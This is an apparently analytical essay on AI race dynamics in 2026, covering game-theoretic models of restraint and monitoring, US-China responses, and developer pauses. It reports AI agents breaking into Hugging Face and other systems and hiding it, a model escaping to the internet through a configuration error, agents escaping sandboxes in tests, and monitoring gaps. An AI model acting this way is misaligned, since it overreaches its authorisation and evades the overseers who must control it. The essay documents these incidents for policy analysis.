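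The United States could also risk being wrong about its rival, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A developer that expects the winner of the AI race to dominate everyone else would have no such protection.

### Making restraint visible

Monitoring computing power would give competitors better evidence of restraint than promises would. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide completely. But Gan points out that laboratories use the same chips to serve customers, improve their models and do safety research. Counting a rival's chips would therefore show only how fast it could go at most, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing.

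Small amounts of cheating may not matter much. In Gan's model, a laboratory that raises the share of its computing power used for research from 25 to 50 percent finishes about four months sooner. A monitor that detects large diversions within a few weeks could therefore be useful even if it misses small ones.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its rival is holding back, and a monitor would detect secret training 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the monitor finds nothing, the developer should raise its estimate to 88 percent. In the earlier example with D = 2,000, the developer would wait at 88 percent but not at 60 percent. If the monitor finds secret training, the estimate falls to zero. Monitoring therefore favours restraint only if competitors mostly keep their promises, although the risk of getting caught gives them a reason to.

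A developer can build up a lead while its newest models remain hidden, but outside evaluators who work inside the company could see those models before their release. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is in the middle range, firms can keep to a safe pace only if a rival's progress becomes visible soon enough. With a constant hazard, a discount rate of 3 and the other values from their example, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.09 in the model's units of time when the hazard is 0.6, and about 0.61 when it is 0.9. A warning that raises the perceived hazard can therefore let firms hold back despite longer delays. Racing also remains a stable outcome when progress is hidden, however dangerous it is.

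Evaluators who check only safety may not slow anyone down. In Gan's model, when every laboratory must use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, racing laboratories raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set the pace. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed, because it provides for outside auditors but sets no speed limit.

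Faster detection can also tempt each side to wait for the other to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision loses little by waiting for confirmation. If both firms reason this way, neither stops. So at intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make stopping early impossible, and further improvements can make it possible again.

Rival companies could agree on a condition under which they would all stop, so that none would have to go first. They might promise to stop training larger models as soon as any of them built a system that could do most AI research without human help. Evaluators would test for that ability and tell all the companies the results at the same time. Companies could still dispute the results or avoid the test, so the agreement would need to settle in advance who runs it and what result would require them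 to stop.

Gan writes that the motive to race could also be removed if every laboratory immediately published all its capability findings. No laboratory could then get ahead, and in the model all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would probably withhold some findings or publish them late, and foreign rivals and criminals could use whatever was published.

### The last-minute sprint

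Better information about a rival's progress can also cause a rush. Tan argues that if the leading developer learns through monitoring that its rival is years from deploying AGI, it can take time over safety. But if a lagging developer learns that its rival is about to deploy, it may release an unsafe system first to avoid losing everything. Monitoring would then reduce the pressure to rush for most of the race but increase it near the end.

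Suppose a laggard's system has a 40 percent chance of failing and its rival's has a 20 percent chance, with V = 100, I = 10 and D = 200. Deploying gives the laggard an expected loss of 30. If it thinks the rival is equally likely to deploy or wait, waiting gives an expected loss of 20, so it waits. If monitoring then shows that the rival will certainly deploy, the expected loss from waiting rises to 40, and the laggard deploys first.

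The laggard will not sprint if the disaster would be severe enough and it knows that its own system is the more dangerous one. When D is above 250, the saviour premium is negative, so the laggard prefers to let the rival win even if the rival is certain to deploy. This threshold assumes that losing to a safe rival is worth zero. If the laggard counts domination by its rival as a loss of 200, it sprints unless D is above 1,050. It may also persuade itself that its system is as safe as its rival's.

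Tan proposes combining verification with a share of the prize for the loser. In the original example with D = 200, guaranteeing the loser a tenth of the prize is enough to stop the sprint, because the laggard then expects to lose 36 by deploying and 32 by letting its rival go first. The guarantee works only if the laggard believes that a winning rival will honor it. An agreed trigger that takes effect well before anyone can deploy AGI would also reduce the danger, since neither side would yet have a system to rush out.

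## Whether rivals and governments believe the warning

Monitoring can show a developer that its rival has stopped, but the developer still needs a reason to stop too. Often that reason is a warning from the rival, and the rival may have a motive to exaggerate. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead. If it frightens the runner-up into pausing for six months while continuing its own work, its lead doubles to a year. If both pause, the lead stays at six months, which still benefits a leader whose rival was catching up.

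Suppose a listener puts the chance of serious danger at 20 percent and thinks the speaker is equally likely to be candid or self-serving. A candid speaker would warn only if the danger were real, while a self-serving one would warn either way. After hearing the warning, the listener should raise its estimate to only 33 percent, or to only 22 percent if it is 90 percent sure that the speaker is self-serving.

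### Believing in the capability but not the danger

Rivals and governments can often check for themselves what a model can do, but nobody can yet test a claim that some future model will escape its developers' control. A suspicious rival or government may therefore accept that the technology is powerful but reject the claim that it is dangerous.

The table applies Tan's payoffs to this problem, again with illustrative numbers. A listener who believes the warning's claim about capability raises its estimate of the prize from 100 to 200. A listener who believes the claim about danger raises its estimate of the harm from a disaster from 500 to 1,000 and lowers its estimate of every system's chance of being safe from 90 to 80 percent. If both sides wait, each gets zero.

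| What the listener accepts | Payoff from deploying | Payoff if the rival deploys | When the listener waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | −50 | Never |
| Only the danger | −130 | −200 | If the rival is at least 35% likely to wait |
| Both | −50 | −200 | If the rival is at least 75% likely to wait |
| Only the capability | 120 | −50 | Never |

A rival or government that believes the AI is capable but not that it is dangerous has the strongest motive to race. It expects to gain four times as much from deploying as it did before the warning, and has no new reason for caution.

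China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, partly adopted this position in September 2026. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, he wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. He took their capability seriously, but he described a danger to Chinese networks, not a catastrophe that both countries would share. He called for stronger AI security, which could mean better defences instead of a faster race.

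### Two laboratories with private warnings

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, examines how suspicion can delay action. It models two competing laboratories, each with a private early warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

One result is a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis is a lag in a system's response that comes from its past state). The laboratories fear losing their position in the race, so they set too high a risk threshold for acting. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce coordinated action.

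A simpler example with invented numbers shows how this fear raises the threshold for acting. Suppose a laboratory would lose 100 if its own system failed, and a safety project costing 10 would remove the danger. Without rivals, the laboratory would start the project once the risk passed 10 percent. If it has a rival and would also lose 30 in position by starting alone, it waits until the risk passes 40 percent. At 20 percent, neither laboratory starts, so each expects to lose 20, although each would lose only 10 if they started together. If each also halves any risk its rival reports, it treats a reported 60 percent as 30 percent, which is still below the 40 percent threshold.

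The other result is that selecting evidence to make a warning sound more severe can undermine trust in everything a laboratory shares. Suppose a test gives an alarming result for 60 percent of dangerous systems and 5 percent of harmless ones. If a laboratory announces one test in advance and the result is alarming, a listener who thought the system had a 20 percent chance of being dangerous should raise that estimate to 75 percent. But if the laboratory may have run 20 independent tests and published only the worst result, the listener should raise it to just 28 percent, because a harmless system would produce at least one alarming result 64 percent of the time.

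A warning is most credible to a rival that is close to verifying the evidence for itself, probably because the rival would soon discover a lie. Suppose the speaker gains 2 points for each month a false warning slows the rival, and loses 20 points from lost credibility when the rival discovers the lie. Lying then benefits the speaker only if the rival needs more than ten months to check.

But a rival that can soon reproduce a result is probably also close in capability, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states that learn they are close may cut safety sharply. A warning may therefore be most believable to the rival most tempted to take risks. A rival further behind has less reason to gamble in that model, but it must take more of the warning on trust. Eric Xu's doubt that Chinese developers could yet feel the risks Americans described fits the position of a rival further behind.

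Laboratories may disclose more if outsiders are suspicious of those that publish nothing. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises an argument by the economists Grossman and Milgrom that firms have a strong incentive to reveal the quality of their products, because buyers assume the worst about firms that don't. Suppose three laboratories have tested their systems and found risks of 10, 20 and 60 percent. If outsiders assume that a laboratory that publishes nothing has the average risk, 30 percent, the two safer ones gain by publishing. Outsiders can then infer that the third is the most dangerous. This works only if outsiders can check the published results and know that every laboratory has run the test.

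### Beijing's response

On 14 September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports. According to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), Guo was answering a question about Amodei's essay, which called for a slowdown, warned about Chinese leadership in AI and asked for continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Guo may have been objecting to the warnings about China more than to those about AI, so his remark is not necessarily a denial that AI is dangerous.

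The next day Guo himself called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The Chinese authorities had released a new edition of their safety guidance on the day of his "fear-mongering" remark. They released it at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

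In 2026, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published guidance called *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. In the preface, the committee wrote that AI was already showing a self-accelerating trend as models learn, optimise and improve themselves. It urged vigilance in case the technology's speed and direction exceed what people can foresee and control. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control, and an appendix covers the risks of AI agents.

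The bilingual framework from the Chinese committee TC260 runs to about 130 pages and appeared two days after Amodei's essay, so the committee is very unlikely to have written it in response. TC260 gave equal weight to development and security, but also called promoting AI innovation the foremost task. The framework is therefore good evidence that Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, but it gives little reason to think they want to slow down.

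Chinese officials had already acted on similar concerns. In May 2026, according to Outlook India, they identified "operational loss of control" as a risk for AI agents and required developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, urged particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Her description closely matches the Hugging Face incident, and she gave it before the American executives' September appeals.

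Chinese state media objected mainly to who would benefit from a slowdown. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a China Daily editorial that called the American executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The newspaper compared their proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, a Global Times article (Chen, 2026), gives a more specific reason for Chinese suspicion. It cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could while preserving America's lead over China. Xin Qiang, a scholar of American affairs at Fudan University, objected in the article to using AI governance to lock in existing advantages. Suspicion on that point doesn't depend on whether Amodei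 is sincere, because he could be right about the danger and still be proposing terms that leave China behind.

The same article lists four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It also cites OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had reached a critical level of cyber capability. Chen presents these disclosures as signs that advanced AI can exceed the limits its developers intend. A Chinese state newspaper thus accepted much of the American companies' evidence but rejected the remedy attached to it.

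Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. According to CNA, Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable. A government that expects technical standards and outside tests to contain a danger has less reason to pause and give up the gains from AI.

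China would also need some assurance about what the United States would do with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses this as a signalling game. The leading state knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty, but the rival doesn't. Better evidence about misalignment would not reduce that uncertainty.

### The sales-pitch criticism

American critics have also asked what the companies gain from their warnings. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argues that the essay is also a "pitch deck", because claiming that AI is the most consequential technology in history attracts investors as well as frightening readers. It also criticises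 Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxation, as too modest for someone who believes that AI could destabilise civilisation within a year or two.

The timing is weak evidence of hypocrisy. Investments this large usually take longer than 17 days to negotiate, and a company that often publishes warnings and often raises money will sometimes do both in the same month. The point about modest remedies was stronger, but it became weaker when Amodei called in September for slower development. The New Republic itself offers an explanation besides hypocrisy, arguing that a company that tried to stop would lose employees to competitors and face lawsuits from investors, while China carried on.

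Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes developers urging governments and rivals to impose the restraint they feel unable to adopt alone. Even an honest developer would have reason to ask for a common rule, since in Gan's model one laboratory achieves far less by slowing alone, although a critic could still call the request an excuse.

Noah Smith, an economics writer, draws the opposite conclusion from the companies' interests. He argues in his newsletter, Noahpinion, that a coordinated slowdown would let upstart competitors catch up, so the leaders' support for one is a clear sign that their fear is sincere. This is persuasive if the slowdown binds only the leaders, but one that also binds the upstarts could protect the leaders' position, as China Daily suspected. The terms of a proposal are therefore better evidence of motive than the strength of its language.

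Other evidence also suggests that the worry isn't just marketing. Smith cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, many with no frontier model to sell, in which the median respondent gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Mint notes that Anthropic warned investors of "existential" dangers in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so companies have a reason to be accurate. But lawyers also list remote dangers to protect the company from such suits.

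In many other industries, people have suspected companies of hiding risks, not exaggerating them. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to classify the ways companies can keep people from learning about a danger. They can influence what research is done, control who sees it, cast doubt on its credibility or avoid acknowledging it. AI developers may have similar incentives, because a company that admits a break-in by its own AI agents invites lawsuits and regulation.

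Smith thinks that advocates of a slowdown must persuade both domestic sceptics and China. The sceptics want to know how software could kill everyone, and he thinks AI researchers tend not to answer carefully. His own answer is that somebody, or a group of rogue AI agents, might use AI to design a devastating virus and order it from a laboratory. Many biologists doubt that even a very capable AI could design such a virus without much better biological data. Smith urges readers to disregard them because experts in other fields have underestimated AI. Those past mistakes are a reason not to rule the scenario out, but they don't show that such a virus is feasible.

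People can believe a warning about AI and still oppose slowing down because of China. Smith thinks it is reasonable to fear that Chinese companies would overtake American ones that slowed down, because he thinks the American lead is small. Some of the people he describes fear Chinese superintelligence more than superintelligence itself, while others think China would never agree to slow down. Stronger evidence that AI is dangerous wouldn't overcome either objection unless it also changed what these people expected China to do.

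### How companies promoted the idea of a race

American politicians had been hearing about a race with China for years before the warnings of 2026. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, and his co-authors studied how technology companies promoted the idea. One of the co-authors describes their work in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

While testifying to the Senate about Facebook's privacy scandal in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would cause the country to fall behind Chinese competitors. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War". He was then chief executive of Scale AI, an AI company that had won a $249 million defence deal in 2022. Lawfare quotes a technology lobbyist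 who used the race with China to argue against letting each state make its own AI rules.

The study shows that companies repeatedly invoked China in support of policies that would benefit them. They and their allies did so to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, which suggests the argument was politically useful in very different disputes. The study doesn't establish how much the companies changed policy, because it collects successful appeals and can't show how often the same appeal failed. Officials also had other reasons for concern, including a 2017 Chinese government plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

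Commercial usefulness doesn't make the claim false either. Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race, though it also reports evidence that they misunderstand China's priorities. It also criticises research organisations that share its main funder, and discloses the connection. Critics in Lawfare go further and reject the comparison with a race, arguing that military AI has no finish line and that competitors quickly copy one another's knowledge. If they are right, the loser gets more of the prize than in Tan's main example, so competitors have less reason to hurry.

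This history makes later warnings harder for China to trust. In a 2024 essay, Amodei argued that allied countries should develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to important chips. Chinese officials who remember that essay could easily see his 2026 proposal as a slower version of the same strategy.

### What surveys have tested

No published survey experiment seems to have measured how warnings like those of 2026 affect public support for slowing down or racing. In a fairly similar experiment in 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults and randomly assigned them different messages about an AI arms race with China. On average, respondents weakly supported both military investment in AI and cooperation with China. Those who had read about the risks of an arms race agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment.

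That survey predates ChatGPT and the recent incidents, and the public doesn't set the pace of development. In a more useful experiment, researchers would describe the same incident to everyone but vary whether the report came from the developer, a victim, an independent investigator or a Chinese laboratory. They could also tell half of each group that China was catching up, and then measure distrust of the source separately from fear of China.

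### Evidence that is hard to dismiss

An incident with an outside victim is harder to dismiss than a forecast, because the victim has its own records and no obvious reason to help the developer sell its model. But a victim may be able to show that a break-in happened without knowing why the AI system did it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect warning shots to be unclear for this reason. They compare AI developers to alchemists who see their colleagues going mad but don't realise that mercury is poisoning them.

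Independent investigators can help establish the cause if they can examine the developer's records and publish findings it dislikes. Their audience must also see them as independent. Beijing may distrust an American institute even if it has no financial ties to any developer, and Washington may distrust a Chinese one. A joint investigation would be slower, but both governments would find it harder to dismiss the result as the other's propaganda.

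For a rival developer, the most convincing evidence is a result it can reproduce on its own system. Suppose it hears a warning it only half trusts and puts the chance that its system is dangerous at 33 percent. It then runs a test that detects 80 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. If the test flags its system, the estimate should rise to 80 percent, even if the developer still thinks whoever gave the warning was self-serving. DeepSeek's own warning that agents can be "untrustworthy" has a similar advantage in China, because it is hard to describe as an American attempt at containment.

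A rival can't reproduce a failure that appears only in models more advanced than its own, and instructions detailed enough to recreate an attack would also teach people how to carry it out. Developers could instead agree on a test that each runs on its own models, without sharing the models. Mint recommends channels where companies and researchers can exchange information directly, since regulators may struggle to keep up with the technical details.

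In *Import AI 468* (2026), an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from *Racing to Ruin* that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their progress and have ways to verify it. The same applies to evidence of danger, so developers would need to publish reassuring results as well as alarming ones.

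## What developers and governments did after public alarms about AI, 2023 to 2026

No one can know what would have happened in 2023 without the letter that called for a pause, or in July 2026 without the break-in at Hugging Face, and investment in AI was already rising before each alarm. The record is still useful because some reactions are much less likely than others to be coincidences.

Suppose that AI companies together announce a major model, data centre or funding round once every two weeks on average, at random times. The chance of at least one such announcement in the 30 days after any given date is then 88 percent, whether or not there was an alarm. Safety pauses are far rarer. If companies announced one every two years on average, the chance of one in the same 30 days would be 4 percent. A pause soon after an alarm is therefore better evidence of a reaction than a model, data centre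 or funding announcement soon after one.

Publicity biases the record in the other direction, because companies have reason to announce a pause for safety but to keep quiet about bringing forward a training run for fear of a rival or a law. The public record therefore probably includes most long pauses and leaves out most decisions to speed up.

### The letters of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the first to sign, and more than 30,000 people eventually did. The letter contained no new incident or test result, so developers mainly learned from it how many researchers were worried enough to sign.

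No developer announced a pause. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter and gave no sign that the letter had changed the company's plans. The same month Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, to speed up its work. Pressure from ChatGPT since late 2022 is enough to explain the merger, so it is weak evidence that the letter sped up development. Musk's founding of xAI is also weak evidence, because he had registered the company before the letter appeared.

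Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed the pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. American officials used the same argument three years later. Schmidt's argument was against slowing down, and he did not claim that the letter was a reason to go faster.

The one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it, so the people leading the race had publicly acknowledged the danger. But the statement specified no action, and signing it required little of them. In July seven American companies promised the White House they would test models for dangerous abilities before release. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their test results to the government. In November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that the most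 advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. None of these steps limited the pace of development.

The statement may have helped these efforts along, but it did not start them. The White House had called in the heads of four AI companies on 4 May, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis on 24 May. Investment also kept growing. Amazon agreed in September to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and ChatGPT's success had already given it reason to think this might be profitable, even without a warning about extinction.

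### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, but the heads of the leading American developers did not.

Six days later OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. In early November Microsoft set up a team to build superintelligence. The timing is weak evidence that either company sped up in response to the call to stop. OpenAI published its targets on the day it completed a corporate restructuring that had taken many months. A revised contract signed as part of that restructuring freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, which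 explains Microsoft's timing much better than the statement does. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, promised a "humanist" superintelligence that people would control, so public worry may have influenced how he described the project more than whether he started it.

In December President Trump signed an order directing officials to challenge state AI laws, and gave American dominance in AI as a reason. His allies in Congress had already tried to block such laws that summer, so the order wasn't a reaction to the statement either.

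### The summer of 2026

The alarms of July 2026 differed from earlier ones because outsiders had been harmed. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* recounts that Hugging Face reported a break-in and that OpenAI acknowledged a few days later that its models were responsible. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to conceal what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its models.

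OpenAI announced its first slowdown on 18 August. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models intended for release, while the company secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). However, Profile reports that training and testing continued on a smaller scale.

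The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. Profile reports the company's estimate that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could do only 83 percent of the work it could otherwise do with those models. Over a year, it would lose about two months of work, compared with two weeks for the pause. However, OpenAI can buy more chips, so the real effect on its pace is probably smaller.

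Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reports that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both companies that slowed down had therefore had their own incidents. A developer whose agents have broken into someone else's systems has a reason to stop and repair its defences even if nobody else finds out. These pauses are strong evidence that incidents slow the company responsible, but we can infer less from them about whether public evidence restrains its rivals.

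Others responded with defensive work. Nvidia initiated an alliance of more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft and SpaceX, to develop protective standards for AI agents, according to Profile. Siegler (2026) notes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by August the White House was also planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release, and Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test them. An alliance or a standards body can increase safety work without changing how fast anyone develops AI.

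The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* also appeared that July and gave the coming debate its slogan. The letter's effect is very hard to separate from that of the break-in, which happened the same month and gave companies a much more pressing reason to act.

On 19 August Siegler thought the frontier was "sort of paused", although he noted that no formal agreement existed. Fifteen days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it called a generational leap. The company had presumably finished most of the work on Astra before July, so the launch doesn't show that the alarm made it hurry. But the August pause was a poor guide to what customers and rivals would see in September.

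### A resignation and an essay

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

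Coxon disclosed no new test or accident. But he gave up his job, which made him more believable than someone who signs a letter, and Hubinger had no product to promote by agreeing with him. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits Coxon with bringing worries about AI safety into the mainstream. Still, there is no sign that any developer changed its plans because he left.

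On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, although progress would "still seem fast". His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He warned that more capable agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

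Amodei's proposal had three parts. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic adopted the first part immediately. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

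*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, replying directly to Amodei, promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. That promise is good evidence that one company's restraint, or at least its openness, prompted another's. It is weaker evidence that the essay changed Altman's mind about pace, since he said OpenAI had been discussing the question for weeks.

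Musk gave qualified support. He replied "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If companies did only that, they would protect the public from new models for a time but keep racing, with less of their work visible to rivals.

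Amodei also had commercial reasons to favor his proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that bound everyone would preserve its position. But Anthropic stood to lose sales if it slowed down alone, and outside evaluators make it harder for a company to promise restraint and then do nothing.

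### The September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September, OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then began its second pause, during which it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

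During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found software flaws and misconfigurations that let some of them escape, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI's frontier models now use stored copies of web pages in training instead of the live internet. This change remains in place for now and may matter more than the 11-day pause.

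On 28 September, news came that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a product because of evidence of danger. But the evidence came from the company's own tests, and outsiders learned of it only when they learned of the decision. Shelving a release also does not necessarily stop the developer from using the model in research.

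The summer's public incidents could still have influenced the decision. A company under investigation, with an angry victim and worried customers, has more to lose from another accident than one with a clean record. A year earlier, OpenAI might have released a model with the same test results.

Outside evaluators found some problems that OpenAI had missed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not checked this. Their pilot review took place earlier in the year, so Amodei's essay can't have prompted it.

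### The argument from China

On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would not slow down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. In the terms of the race models, he assumed that the rival would never wait and that the loser would get almost none of the prize. A side that believes both will not wait, whatever warnings it receives about a danger that all systems share equally.

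Trump also rejected a slowdown after Amodei's essay, and the six-company accord he presided over at the end of September did not limit the pace of AI development. The administration held this position before the alarms of 2026, having called its July 2025 AI policy *Winning the Race*. The alarms therefore neither created nor changed American policy on pace.

Amodei accepted part of Bessent's argument, since he wanted any slowdown to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China, as The Indian Express reports. The size of the American lead therefore limits how long a pause can last. If the lead is six months and China keeps its pace, a total halt of more than six months would let China pull ahead. Chip restrictions can allow a longer pause, but China also learns from them that the United States means to stay ahead, which makes Chinese restraint less likely.

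The size of the US lead over China therefore matters a great deal. Alberto thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the American position. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, disputes the premise that China would carry on at full speed. A former chief executive of the job site Indeed, he calls the argument about China a "self-serving con". He cites an estimate that Chinese companies own 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and argues that they make much of their progress by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

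Hyams sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI regulation, but whether his argument holds depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models. The argument also supports less than he claims, because a company that copies a leader can keep catching up while the leader stands still, and slows down only once little is left to copy. An American pause could therefore erase most of the American lead even if China never moved ahead.

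Xu's remark is still the best evidence from September that alarm sped anyone up, but it doesn't show that any Chinese laboratory changed its schedule.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments were already planning to talk about AI when the agents broke into Hugging Face. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that, after a summit in Beijing in May 2026, both governments confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a dialogue between them. Bessent said at the time that one aim was to keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview the month before. Fear of misuse is therefore a more likely cause of the dialogue than the events of the summer.

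On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced that the next exchange would take place by November and that they would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI". The two sides had not announced the channel in May. It would be useful in incidents like the summer's, since AI agents from one country could break into systems in the other. The July break-in is therefore a plausible cause of the channel, though no official seems to have given it as the reason.

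Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before a warning channel between the United States and China could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. In September, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. By mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

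Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). There seems to be no public report of a separate November session of the dialogue, so the summit may have replaced it, or officials may have met privately.

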